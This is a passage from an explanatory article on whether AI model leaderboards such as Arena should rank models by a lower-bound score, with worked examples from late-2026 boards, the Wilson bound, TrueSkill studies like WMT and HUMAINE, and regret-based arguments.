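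By the rule of thumb from the earlier sections, a standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. This gives the lead a newcomer needs to stay ahead of an established model with 20,000 votes:

| Newcomer's votes | Lead needed at k = 1.96 | Lead needed at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 points | 26 points |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 16 points |
| 5,000 | 5 points | 7 points |
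| 10,000 | 2 points | 3 points |

When the beliefs about two models are independent and Gaussian, the model with the higher mean is more likely than not to be the stronger one. So whenever a lower-bound score reverses the order of two models' means, it puts the probably weaker model in front. The score ranks models by how weak they might plausibly be, rather than by which is better, and whether that is appropriate depends on what someone is using the ranking to decide.

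### The text board in early September 2026

Arena's text leaderboard for 31 August to 6 September 2026 is a good worked example because two of its top five models had only about 3,000 votes each, while the other three each had more than 27,000. The figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's leaderboards by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home). The summary lists the top ten models and, below them, only Chinese models, so eleventh place and several lower places are missing.

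The 95 percent lower limit is the score minus the published half-width. The three-sigma lower limit is the score minus the half-width divided by 1.96 and multiplied by 3. Claude Fable 5.1's half-width of 11 points becomes 16.8, so its score of 1504 has a three-sigma lower limit of 1487.2. In the table, "High" and "Max" are settings for how much reasoning a model does, and the places in brackets count only the models listed.

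| Model | Score | Votes | 95% lower limit | Three-sigma score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 | 1502 (1st) | 1499.3 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 High | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 1501 (2nd) | 1498.9 (2nd) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 Max | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 1493 (5th) | 1487.2 (6th) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 1502 ± 4 | 60,103 | 1498 (3rd) | 1495.9 (3rd) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1499 ± 10 | 3,240 | 1489 (7th) | 1483.7 (9th) |
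| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ± 3 | 76,015 | 1495 (4th) | 1493.4 (4th) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ± 4 | 61,238 | 1490 (6th) | 1487.9 (5th) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash High | 1494 ± 9 | 5,125 | 1485 (10th) | 1480.2 (11th) |
| Claude Opus 5 High | 1493 ± 5 | 35,174 | 1488 (8th) | 1485.3 (7th) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 | 1487 (9th) | 1484.3 (8th) |
| Kimi K3 Max (12th by score) | 1489 ± 5 | 18,090 | 1484 (11th) | 1481.3 (10th) |

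Fable 5.1 drops from third to fifth or sixth, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 drops from fifth to seventh or ninth. The missing eleventh model, which must have scored between 1489 and 1492, could push Muse Spark 1.2 down to tenth at three sigma. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the other model with a wide interval, falls from eighth to tenth or eleventh. The top two stay in place because their scores are almost equally uncertain.

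Fable 5.1 led Opus 4.7 by 10 points, but its standard error was about 3.6 points larger, so it falls behind when k exceeds about 2.8. It ranks fifth at k = 2.33, the true 1 percent quantile, and sixth at k = 3, which Herbrich and colleagues called the 1 percent quantile. The sixth place is uncertain because Arena rounds its published figures. If Fable 5.1's true half-width were 10.5 instead of the published 11, it would still rank ahead of Opus 4.7 at k = 3.

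If we treat the scores as independent Gaussian beliefs, Fable 5.1 had about a 95 percent chance of being stronger than Opus 4.7, but the three-sigma rule still ranked Fable 5.1 lower.

A new model that entered the board with the leader's score of 1507 but only the minimum 1,000 votes would have had a three-sigma score of about 1474. That is below Kimi K3, which was twelfth, and just above GLM 5.3 Max, which was twentieth.

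### Why the web-development order barely moved

Arena also ranks models on building web pages. In the same week, the top ten on that board spanned 172 points, compared with 15 on the text board. The intervals were also wider, because the board collects fewer votes, but the increase in the gaps between models was much larger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 1797 ± 24 from 1,199 votes, and Fable 5.1 was second with 1762 ± 16. At the 95 percent limit their scores become 1773 and 1746, and at three sigma 1760 and 1738. The third model had 1688 before any penalty, so the top two keep their places in both cases.

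The top eight models keep their order at both levels of caution. The third and fourth were only 2 points apart, but the third had a much narrower interval, so its lead grows to 10 points at the 95 percent lower bound. Below the top eight, one pair of models separated by a single point changes places.

Herbrich and colleagues noticed a similar contrast on Xbox Live, where skills were bunched together in games of chance such as UNO and widely spread in realistic racing games. A penalty of a given size reorders far more players when their skills are bunched together, as the models' scores are at the top of Arena's text board.

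### What later votes did to the demoted scores

If a lower-bound score protects a leaderboard from new models that score high by luck, the scores of the models it demotes should tend to fall as votes arrive. Fable 5.1's text score barely changed. 网易's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), NetEase's copy of a summary by IT之家, lists it at 1501 ± 6 in early October, with 13,063 votes. IT之家's own tables list it at 1502 in mid-November, 1503 a week later, and 1502 ± 5 in the last week of November, with 22,920 votes.

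By the end of November, Fable 5 had a score of 1504, Opus 4.6 High 1503, Fable 5.1 1502 and Opus 4.7 High 1501. This was the same order as in September before any penalty. One-point gaps are weak evidence, but these scores don't support having moved Fable 5.1 down.

Muse Spark 1.2 has no later score in these tables. A score of 1499 would have put it in the top ten in October, so by then either its score had fallen or Arena had stopped listing it.

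The summaries allow the same check on other newcomers. The next table lists every model that had an interval of ±8 or wider on a July, September or October text board and at least three times as many votes on a later one. The July figures are from IT之家.

| Model | Early score | Early votes | 95% lower limit | Later score | Later votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1505 ± 8 (July) | 7,252 | 1497 | 1504 | 45,277 |
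| Muse Spark 1.1 | 1490 ± 10 (July) | 3,750 | 1480 | 1492 | 24,064 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 Max | 1504 ± 11 (September) | 2,906 | 1493 | 1502 | 22,920 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash High | 1494 ± 9 (September) | 5,125 | 1485 | 1497 | 62,675 |
| Gemini 4 Argon High | 1525 ± 9 (October) | 4,892 | 1516 | 1520 | 28,856 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 High | 1507 ± 8 (October) | 6,272 | 1499 | 1507 | 18,959 |

The scores fell by half a point on average, and none fell as far as its lower limit. The plain score predicted the later score better than the lower limit did for every model except Gemini 4 Argon, where the two were about equally far off. In July, ranking by lower limit would have moved Fable 5 from first place to third, behind two Opus models with over 45,000 votes each. In October, it would have moved Opus 5.5 from second to fourth. By late November, both models scored higher than every model that ranking by lower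 limit would have put above them.

This sample favours newcomers, however, because a model from outside China disappears from IT Home's tables when it leaves the top ten. The table above is therefore bound to miss some models whose scores fell sharply. Chinese models stay visible further down, and one of them, Qwen 3.8 Max, fell a long way. It entered the text board in sixth place with a score of 1497, according to an unsigned news summary of the early August rankings. By early September it was 22nd with 1480 ± 6, and in late November it had 1484 ± 4. The summary doesn't give the August interval, but if the model had about 3,000 votes at the time, a lower-bound ranking would have scored it near 1485, almost exactly where its score later settled.

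The web-development board turned out quite differently:

| Model | Score in early September | 95% lower limit | Three-sigma score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Max | 1797 ± 24 | 1773 | 1760 | 1764 ± 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 Max | 1762 ± 16 | 1746 | 1738 | 1742 ± 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 Max | 1688 ± 8 | 1680 | 1676 | 1691 ± 6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max 0902 | 1686 ± 16 | 1670 | 1662 | 1673 ± 6 |
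| Kimi K3 Max | 1674 ± 11 | 1663 | 1657 | 1658 ± 6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1670 ± 12 | 1658 | 1652 | 1671 ± 12 |

Three of the six scores ended below their 95 percent lower limits. Sampling error is a poor explanation, because it should put only about one score in forty below its limit. The whole scale had not dropped either, since Opus 5 and the older Qwen 3.8 Max hardly moved. The set of opponents changed considerably over those months as strong new models arrived, and a change in opponents can move a score by itself when the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified.

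For four of these six models, the lower-bound score predicted the later score better. But using it would not have improved the ranking. The only pair that has since changed places is Kimi K3 and the older Qwen 3.8 Max, whose September intervals were ±11 and ±12. These are so close that no reasonable k would have swapped the two models.

In these months the rule reordered models mainly on the text board, where most of the newcomers' scores held up. It barely changed the order on the web-development board, where several newcomers' scores were too high. Two boards over one autumn are a small sample, but the pattern fits the swap condition, since the rule responds to differences in interval width whether or not the scores are inflated.

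### How review sites use the Wilson bound

Websites that sort reviews or comments by readers' votes have a simpler form of the same problem. A comment whose only vote is favourable has 100 percent approval, so sorting by approval rate would put it above one that 90 out of 100 readers liked. A common remedy is to sort by the lower end of an interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Reddit adopted this method for ordering comments in 2009.

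Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the approval rate would not work here. The standard error of a share p from n votes is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when everyone agrees, so the comment with one vote would keep its 100 percent. Wilson's method instead takes each possible true share, works out the standard error that share would imply, and asks whether the observed share is within z standard errors of it. The smallest share that passes is the lower bound:

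Wilson lower bound = (p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With z at 1.96, the comment with one vote gets 21 percent and the comment with 90 out of 100 gets 83 percent.

The Wilson formula also works for a model that has won all of its first three votes, for which the Bradley-Terry fit gives no finite score. The model's Wilson bound is 44 percent, which would place it about 43 points below its opponents if they were all equally strong. With more votes and less lopsided results, the two methods agree closely. For a model that wins 60 votes out of 100 against a single opponent, the Wilson bound is 50.2 percent, and the lower end of the Bradley-Terry interval implies 50.1 percent. Since Arena waits for 1,000 votes, it would gain very little from using the Wilson bound.

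An arena could not simply sort models by the Wilson bound on their win rates, because readers judge each comment on its own, while a model's win rate depends on which opponents it faced. The arena would first have to estimate each model's strength and then subtract a margin for uncertainty.

Comment sorting also has a feedback problem. Fewer people see a comment near the bottom of the page, so it collects fewer votes and its bound stays low. An arena can avoid this because it chooses which models meet. But a model can rise from a low starting score only if the site keeps giving it battles, and some models stop getting them. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes on the text board in mid-November and 4,255 two weeks later, while Gemini 4 Argon went from 20,779 to 28,856. On the web-development board, Qwen 3.8 Max had 3,223 votes in early September and 3,351 at the end of November, and its interval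 was ±12 both times.

In late November, Carbon ranked first at 1527 ± 10, ahead of Argon at 1520 ± 5. On these rounded figures, the two swap places when k is about 2.7, so Carbon would stay first at the 95 percent limit but fall behind Argon at three sigma. Without new votes, Carbon's penalty would stay the same however good the model was.

### Players who protect a displayed rating

Herbrich and colleagues report that once Xbox Live displayed skill estimates, players often took them as a reward or punishment for how they had played. Some tried to protect or raise their estimate by choosing opponents carefully or cheating, and others stopped playing.

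TrueSkill adds uncertainty only when someone plays, so an idle player's displayed score never declines, and someone who has just had a lucky run can keep the benefit by not playing. New players usually gain by playing on, though, because their σ is large and almost any result reduces it, which shrinks the three-sigma penalty. Stopping becomes tempting later, when σ is near its minimum and another game can add little to the displayed score but a surprising loss can lower it a lot.

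AI developers cannot choose their models' opponents in anonymous battles, but they decide when to release or replace a model. On a board sorted by score alone, a developer whose model has started well has nothing to gain from more votes, since the score is as likely to fall as to rise. With a lower-bound score, going from 1,000 votes to 2,000 would cut the three-sigma penalty from about 33 points to 23, so a model would gain about 10 points even if its estimated strength had not changed. Developers would then have a reason to want more battles for their models, and how the site distributes battles would matter more.

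## What happened when AI systems were ranked with Gaussian ratings

Researchers have ranked AI systems with TrueSkill and similar ratings since 2014. None of the projects described here reports a ranking by lower-bound score, and those that name their sorting rule use the mean or another central estimate. Several used the uncertainty in the ratings to decide which systems to compare next.

### The WMT translation contests

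The fullest precedent is the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly contest between translation systems. WMT used TrueSkill for its official human rankings from 2014 to 2016. A judge saw a sentence, a reference translation and five systems' translations, and ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. WMT then split each ranking into ten pairwise comparisons.

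Before TrueSkill, WMT ranked systems by how often they won. For years it counted a tie as a win for both sides, and in 2012 and 2013 it left ties out. The version without ties, called Expected Wins, averages a system's win rates against each other system. In *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2014), Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme objected that such win rates ignore the strength of the opponents, so a system could rank highly by being compared with weak ones.

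They tested TrueSkill on the 2013 contest, which covered ten language pairs. Its rivals were Expected Wins and a Thurstone model by Hopkins and May, which estimates one mean per system from all the comparisons together. Each method learned from between 400 and 6,400 comparisons. Some of these training sets came from researchers alone, and others mixed researchers with paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The methods then had to predict whether researchers had judged each of 2,000 other comparisons a win, a loss or a tie:

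| Training comparisons | Expected Wins | Hopkins and May | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, researchers and crowd | 46.5% | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| 400, researchers only | 46.0% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| 6,400, researchers and crowd | 48.7% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| 6,400, researchers only | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

No method that uses only the identities of the two competing systems could have scored above 52.5 percent. TrueSkill led by 2.1 points with 400 researcher comparisons, but by only 0.1 with 6,400, a lead too small to mean much.

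Even the larger lead may not come from the rating method. TrueSkill selected its own training comparisons, favouring evenly matched systems, while the other methods used random ones. Sakaguchi and colleagues did not test TrueSkill on random comparisons, so their results cannot separate the effect of the rating method from the effect of how comparisons were selected.

They also measured perplexity, which scores the predicted probabilities instead of the single most likely outcome. Lower is better, and a model that gives all three outcomes equal chances scores 3. Both Gaussian models scored between about 2.8 and 3. The two models were level when trained on the mixed judgements, and Hopkins and May's model did better on researchers' judgements alone. Perplexity is the more relevant test for a lower-bound score, because the size of the penalty depends on the predicted probabilities.

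### How WMT adapted TrueSkill to fixed systems

A translation system does not improve during a contest, so Sakaguchi and colleagues set the dynamics term τ to zero. One-pass TrueSkill still depends on the order of the comparisons. To reduce this effect, they increased the performance spread with the amount of data:

β = 0.025 × number of comparisons × σ².

With a starting σ of 0.5, β is 2.5 for 400 comparisons, which is 5 times the starting σ, and 40 for 6,400 comparisons, which is 80 times. On Xbox Live, β was half the starting σ.

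With a very large β, each comparison changes the ratings so little that the order of comparisons hardly matters, but σ also stops measuring uncertainty. Suppose 13 systems, the number that entered the French-English contest, share the comparisons evenly. Under the TrueSkill update equations, σ falls from 0.5 to just under 0.4 after 400 comparisons but only to about 0.49 after 6,400, so a system with more data looks less certain. A lower-bound score based on this σ would subtract almost the same amount from every system's rating.

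The large β also removes much of the adjustment for opponents' strength. At 6,400 comparisons, beating the strongest system raises a system's mean only slightly more than beating the weakest. The match-quality formula stopped working because it scored nearly every pairing as equally good, so Sakaguchi and colleagues replaced it with one that depends only on the difference between the two systems' means.

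WMT published its rankings as clusters of systems that the data could not separate, and it built the clusters by resampling. In the 2014 study, Sakaguchi and colleagues ran TrueSkill 100 times, dropped each system's two best and two worst ranks, and grouped systems whose remaining ranges overlapped. The spread of ranks across runs therefore showed which systems the data could separate, which σ could not do. For French-English, TrueSkill put the 13 systems in the same order with 1,000 comparisons as with 25,000. The official 2013 ranking had used 80,000 comparisons to form eight clusters.

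In 2017 WMT replaced pairwise ranking with direct assessment, in which a judge scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. The two methods had produced similar rankings when WMT tried both in 2016. WMT switched for practical reasons to do with collecting judgements, not because Gaussian ratings had failed. The number of comparisons needed for a reliable ranking grows with the square of the number of systems, while the number of direct scores needed grows linearly. Direct scores also give some idea of a translation's absolute quality, and organisers could catch careless workers by including deliberately damaged translations.

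### Games between language models

*LLMArena* (2024) later used TrueSkill for something closer to its original purpose, rating language models that play games against each other. The paper's rationale was that beating a strong opponent should raise a model's rating more than beating a weak one. That is a reason to prefer TrueSkill to raw win rates, but not to Elo or Bradley-Terry, which have the same property.

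*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project, a collection of text games that test skills such as negotiation and bluffing. They report ratings for 283 models, including 64 hosted by the site, and group all human players under one entry called "Humanity". Each model starts with the Xbox prior. They found that TrueSkill reached a reliable estimate faster than Elo, which fits the Halo 2 results, where most of TrueSkill's advantage came in a player's first games.

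According to TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill*, each model has a separate rating for each game, and the site also shows each model's performance as a percentile. Neither account specifies whether the leaderboard sorts by the mean or by a lower bound. The choice could matter a great deal. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* analyses about 38,000 TextArena matches between 57 models, and some human players, in 30 games. That is at most about 44 matches per model per game on average, which by the earlier rule of thumb gives an interval of about 100 Arena points either way. It also separates wins by good play from wins by default, such as when the opponent runs out of time or keeps making illegal moves, whereas a single TrueSkill rating combines the two.

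In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six language models write short programs and predict the output of one another's programs. Running the code gave the right answers, so the method needed no human judges. Over 50 rounds, each model predicted every program's output several times, with the answer options shuffled. Two models drew if their shares of correct answers differed by less than 0.05. Otherwise the model with the higher share won.

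Gould and colleagues report each model's mean and σ but do not use a lower bound. Claude Sonnet 4 finished well ahead of the other five models. When they compared different ways to run the game, they averaged each rating over its last 100 updates, which smooths out the fluctuations of a one-pass system. All the models answered the same questions, so none could benefit from easier opponents, and a simple average of correct answers would also have ranked them. Turning each margin into a win, loss or draw discards information that the average would keep.

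*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) has models debate the answers to test questions and rates them with TrueSkill for stability. When one new model joined, the Bradley-Terry score of DeepSeek V3 rose from 1963 to 1981, while the TrueSkill ratings of established models barely moved. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry scale is arbitrary, so all the scores may have risen together, and the 18-point rise alone does not show a problem. TrueSkill's stability also has a drawback, because the one-pass version never re-evaluates earlier results.

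### Glicko and Bradley-Terry on the same votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared four rating methods on 244,978 votes from Chatbot Arena, which makes it more useful for the choice facing Arena than any of these projects. It left out TrueSkill but included Glicko, which, like TrueSkill, keeps an uncertainty for each player. Another of the four methods, a Markov chain, ranks models by simulating walkers who tend to move from losers to winners.

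The Arena votes covered 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 match-ups per model. A second dataset, SLAM, had 2,858 votes spread almost evenly across 11 models. Daynauth and colleagues fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and scored how well its predicted wins matched actual wins in the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. They also counted how often the method ranked three models in the order A, B, C when A usually beat B and B usually beat C.

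| Method | Arena, predicted wins | Arena, trios in order | SLAM, predicted wins | SLAM, trios in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 68.2% | 0.87 | 52.5% |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 56.5% | 0.88 | 53.3% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.82 | 77.3% | 0.87 | 56.7% |
| Markov chain | 0.77 | 51.4% | 0.88 | 51.7% |

The researchers recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven vote counts, although Bradley-Terry kept far more of the Arena trios in order. They reject Elo, despite its high prediction score, because its results changed too much with K and the order of the votes. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) repeats the recommendation for a general audience and warns that Bradley-Terry can make a newer model look stronger than it is.

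The argument for Glicko, that its rating deviation stops models with few votes from ranking too high, would hold if Glicko sorted by a lower bound, but Daynauth and colleagues describe no such rule. On its own, a large deviation makes a newcomer's rating move more after each result. The starting value keeps the rating from rising quite as far at first, but with Glicko's usual starting deviation of 350 points, it would have only about a thousandth of the weight after 954 votes.

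The low Bradley-Terry prediction score is also questionable. Daynauth and colleagues attribute it to models with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, and compare the problem to predicting rare events. But losses were about a quarter of those results, so they were not rare, and a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each model's total wins in the votes it was fitted to. The low score may instead be due to ties, because the formula they give for the fit counts only wins and losses. It would predict too many wins if they applied it to all the votes, including ties.

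### Small expert panels

A company choosing between AI tools might ask a dozen specialists for a few hundred judgements. If 300 votes cover ten systems, each system appears in 60 votes and its score has an interval of about 88 points either way. With so few votes, the prior matters a lot. If the systems' true strengths have a standard deviation of 50 points, a prior with the same standard deviation moves each score about 45 percent of the way to the average. For a model with 20,000 votes, it moves the score only about a quarter of one percent of the way.

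*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) used a larger expert panel, and it does use TrueSkill. The panel of 194 designers, developers and other professionals compared websites that ten AI tools had built from the same 30 briefs. They cast 4,075 votes on which project they would be more likely to deliver to a client, and could not choose a tie. Jung and colleagues preferred comparisons to ratings because designers use rating scales differently from one another, whereas WMT chose ratings over comparisons in 2017.

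The researchers turned off drift, gave each tool a separate rating for each brief and ranked the tools by their mean ratings averaged across briefs. Orchids came first with 30.12, and Figma Make was second with 27.46. The published σ values all lie between 1.68 and 1.77, so subtracting three σ leaves all ten tools in the same order. The closest pair that could swap are 0.10 points apart, and would do so only if k, the multiple of σ subtracted, exceeded 10. The scheduling kept the uncertainties nearly equal by balancing how often each tool appeared.

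The published σ values also seem too large for what they describe. Each tool received about 27 votes per brief, and TrueSkill's equations leave σ at about 1.7 after that many. So 1.7 is the uncertainty of a rating on one brief. If the errors on different briefs are independent, the average over 30 briefs has an uncertainty of 1.7 divided by the square root of 30, or about 0.3. A three-sigma penalty should then be about 0.9 points instead of 5.1. Anyone computing a lower bound from a table like this has to check which quantity the σ belongs to. (The smaller figure covers only these 30 briefs. Predicting results on new ones would require adding the variation between briefs.)

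### Careless raters

On a small panel, one careless judge can change the result. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a reliability q between 0 and 1. With probability q the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise the rater flips a coin:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = q × (Bradley-Terry chance) + (1 − q) × ½.

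The fit first estimates how likely each vote is to be a real judgement, given the current scores and reliabilities. It then re-estimates the scores and reliabilities, weighting each vote by that probability, and repeats both steps. Raters who keep disagreeing with the emerging ranking lose influence. This helps with random clicking, but would also reduce the influence of someone with good judgement and unusual taste.

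Their most informative dataset has 4,074 comparisons of 28 image-compression systems by 112 people. About half the votes came from people who had passed tests of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality. Aczel and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters and counted how often each method put the right system first:

| Votes from | Number of votes | Bradley-Terry with a prior | With rater reliability added |
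|---|---|---|---|
| Screened raters | 2,012 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened raters | 2,062 | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| Both groups | 4,074 | 75.3% | 99.3% |

When the method did not account for rater reliability, adding the unscreened votes to the screened ones doubled the data but made it worse at finding the best system. Doubling the votes would normally shrink the standard error by about 30 percent, so a lower-bound score would have subtracted less from each system despite the worse result.

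A stronger prior achieved nearly the same improvement. In this method, the prior acts roughly like a number of extra wins credited to every system. Raising that number from 4 to 99 increased the success rate on the combined votes from 77 to 99.5 percent, even without rater reliability, but the order of the remaining systems matched the reference ranking slightly less well. A strong prior pulls scores towards the middle, especially for systems with few votes, so near the top of a board it works much like a lower-bound penalty.

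Modelling reliability raised the success rate only slightly on HUMAINE, the largest dataset (105,220 comparisons), from 97.4 to 98.5 percent. Aczel and colleagues rank systems by point estimates and report intervals separately. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of rating and paid for the image-compression study.

Experts are not necessarily the right judges, either. In the WMT tests, training on researchers' judgements alone usually gave better predictions than adding the crowd's, but the predictions were also tested against researchers' judgements. Jung and colleagues note that professional designers' taste matches ordinary users' only moderately well. An expert panel is better suited to a firm that wants work its clients' designers will accept than to a public ranking of chatbots.

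### HUMAINE's paid, stratified sample

HUMAINE comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies. The first release, described in Prolific's *HUMAINE*, had 21,352 judgements on 27 models, far fewer than Arena's nine million votes. But Prolific knew who its voters were, because it recruited them from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics in the United States and Britain. It then weighted the results to match census data.

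The later version, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), covers 28 models and 23,404 participants. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four narrower qualities. Participants earned £9 an hour and each task took about 15 minutes, so each comparison cost about £2.25 in pay. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the dataset later had 174,000 votes on 33 models.

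HUMAINE used TrueSkill only to choose which models to compare. A separate TrueSkill tournament ran in each of the 22 groups and picked pairs whose results were hard to predict. For the published ranking, Petrova and colleagues pooled all the comparisons and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an added parameter for ties. They ranked models by mean score, which is the expected number of points a model would earn by playing every other model once.

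Each group had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model, enough for an interval of 50 to 60 Arena points either way. Petrova and colleagues used partial pooling to limit the effect of chance results. They gave each model an overall strength plus an adjustment for each group, and they estimated the typical size of these adjustments from the data. If the apparent differences between groups look like noise, the adjustments shrink towards zero. Unlike a lower-bound penalty, partial pooling corrects unusually low group results as well as unusually high ones.

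Voters' age affected the rankings most, moving a model's rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The fit also gave a 95.6 percent chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall. Readers can see from this probability how secure first place is, without the site moving any model down the list.

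### Choosing which pairs to compare

The WMT study and HUMAINE both concentrated votes on evenly matched systems, but a site also has to test newcomers. One way is to turn the lower-bound score upside down. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) uses TrueSkill to rate the standing instructions given to a language model, and chooses which to try next by

mean + 2σ.

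A new set of instructions with the Xbox prior scores 41.7 on this rule, so it soon gets tested, but it scores 0 on Microsoft's leaderboard rule. An arena could use both, choosing battles by an upper bound and publishing a ranking by a lower one. A promising new model would then start low on the leaderboard but quickly get the votes it needed to climb.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method from Google Research, which treats the comparison of two models as a pair of bets, one on each model. Both bets start with a stake of 1. Each vote makes one stake grow and the other shrink, and the comparison stops when either reaches 20. The chance of declaring the weaker model the winner is then at most 5 percent, even with a check after every vote. An ordinary 95 percent interval does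 not give this guarantee if voting stops as soon as the result looks clear.

A sorting algorithm decides which models to compare, and the winners determine the ranking, so the models need no scores. The method also chooses prompts on which a language model predicts people are likely to have a clear preference, and reweights the votes to correct for that choice. It produced accurate rankings with about 7 to 22 percent of the full evaluation budget.

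An arena could adopt only part of this, because its users write the prompts and about a quarter of them vote for a tie, which the method does not allow. Close contests would also still take many votes to settle. With randomly chosen prompts, the formula of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues implies about 150 votes for a pair that splits 60 to 40, but about 15,000 for one that splits 51 to 49. The scores of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon in late November 2026 imply a 51 to 49 split, and Carbon had only 4,255 votes against all its opponents combined.

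## Which decisions a lower-bound ranking serves

The argument for ranking AI models by a lower bound has three premises. The first is that people act on the top of a ranking, so it matters which models are there. The second is that ranking a weak model too high does more harm than ranking a strong one too low. The third is that a site's estimates of strength are much more precise for some models than for others. The argument needs this last premise because subtracting the same penalty from every model's score would leave the ranking unchanged.

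On the text board of early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 Max had a score of 1504 ± 11 from 2,906 votes, and its Claude Opus 4.6 had 1498 ± 3 from 76,015. Ranking by the 95 percent lower limit puts Opus 4.6 ahead, 1495 to 1493, but Fable 5.1 is probably the stronger model. The standard errors are 5.6 points for Fable 5.1 and 1.5 for Opus 4.6. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.8 points, and Fable 5.1's 6-point lead is 1.03 times that. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, and the prior is flat (no score is favored before the votes are counted), the probability that Fable 5.1 is stronger is 85 percent.

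### Who acts on the top rank

People act on rankings in other fields too. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, wrote that when figures on British hospitals come out, the media immediately rank them and scrutinise the apparent best and worst. In Seattle and the surrounding county, researchers offered low-income families help with moving to neighbourhoods of high upward mobility, defined as the third of neighbourhoods with the highest estimated mobility. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, showed that a neighbourhood's place in that third may reflect only statistical noise.

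First place on an arena leaderboard probably attracts the most attention, but in September the lower-bound rule would not have changed it. The rule moved models between third and eleventh place, where readers are more likely to be comparing particular models for a purpose. Those readers also have prices to consider. The table published by IT之家 lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Opus 4.6 cost half as much for both. Fable 5.1's 6-point lead means that voters would prefer its answer 50.9 percent of the time, so many buyers would sensibly choose Opus 4.6. They would do the same if Fable 5.1 had 76,000 votes, so their choice is not a reason to penalize uncertainty.

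### How much worse overrating has to be

Suppose a user has to pick one of the two models, and their regret is the number of points by which the chosen model is weaker, or zero if it is stronger. Picking Fable 5.1 has an expected regret of 0.46 points, because it is probably stronger and, if it isn't, it is probably only slightly weaker. Picking Opus 4.6 has an expected regret of 6.46 points. Ranking Fable 5.1 below Opus 4.6 is therefore right only for someone who minds a point lost by wrongly picking Fable 5.1 at least 14 times as much as a point lost by wrongly picking Opus 4.6. If the user cares only about whether the pick is wrong, and not by how much, the required ratio is 5.6 to 1. At three sigma the rule also puts Fable 5.1 below Opus 4.7, which scored 10 points less. Justifying that ranking by regret takes a ratio of almost 90 to 1.

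A user who treats the models impartially does best to choose the one with the higher score, even when the difference is not statistically significant. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, recount a 1950 proof of this by the statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur. Bahadur assumed equally precise measurements and compared all rules that treat the options impartially. He showed that choosing the option with the highest average gives the lowest expected regret, whatever the true values. A rule that first tests whether the options differ, and spreads its choice among them if the test finds no difference, does worse. Bahadur and Herbert Robbins later reinforced the result for two options measured with unequal precision.

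Some decisions do have lopsided losses. For example, a firm may need a model that meets a minimum score but gain nothing from a higher one. If the minimum is 1490, Fable 5.1 has a 0.6 percent chance of falling short and Opus 4.6 has practically none, so the lower-bound ranking correctly places Opus 4.6 first. Its advantage disappears at a minimum of about 1496. At 1500, Fable 5.1 has a 76 percent chance of meeting the minimum and Opus 4.6 has a 10 percent chance.

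A lower-bound ranking also suits public claims, because a developer that advertises its model as better than a rival's needs stronger evidence than a customer who only has to pick one of them. An official who certifies models for public use needs stronger evidence too, if a wrongly certified model causes harm and the developer of a wrongly rejected one can reapply next month.

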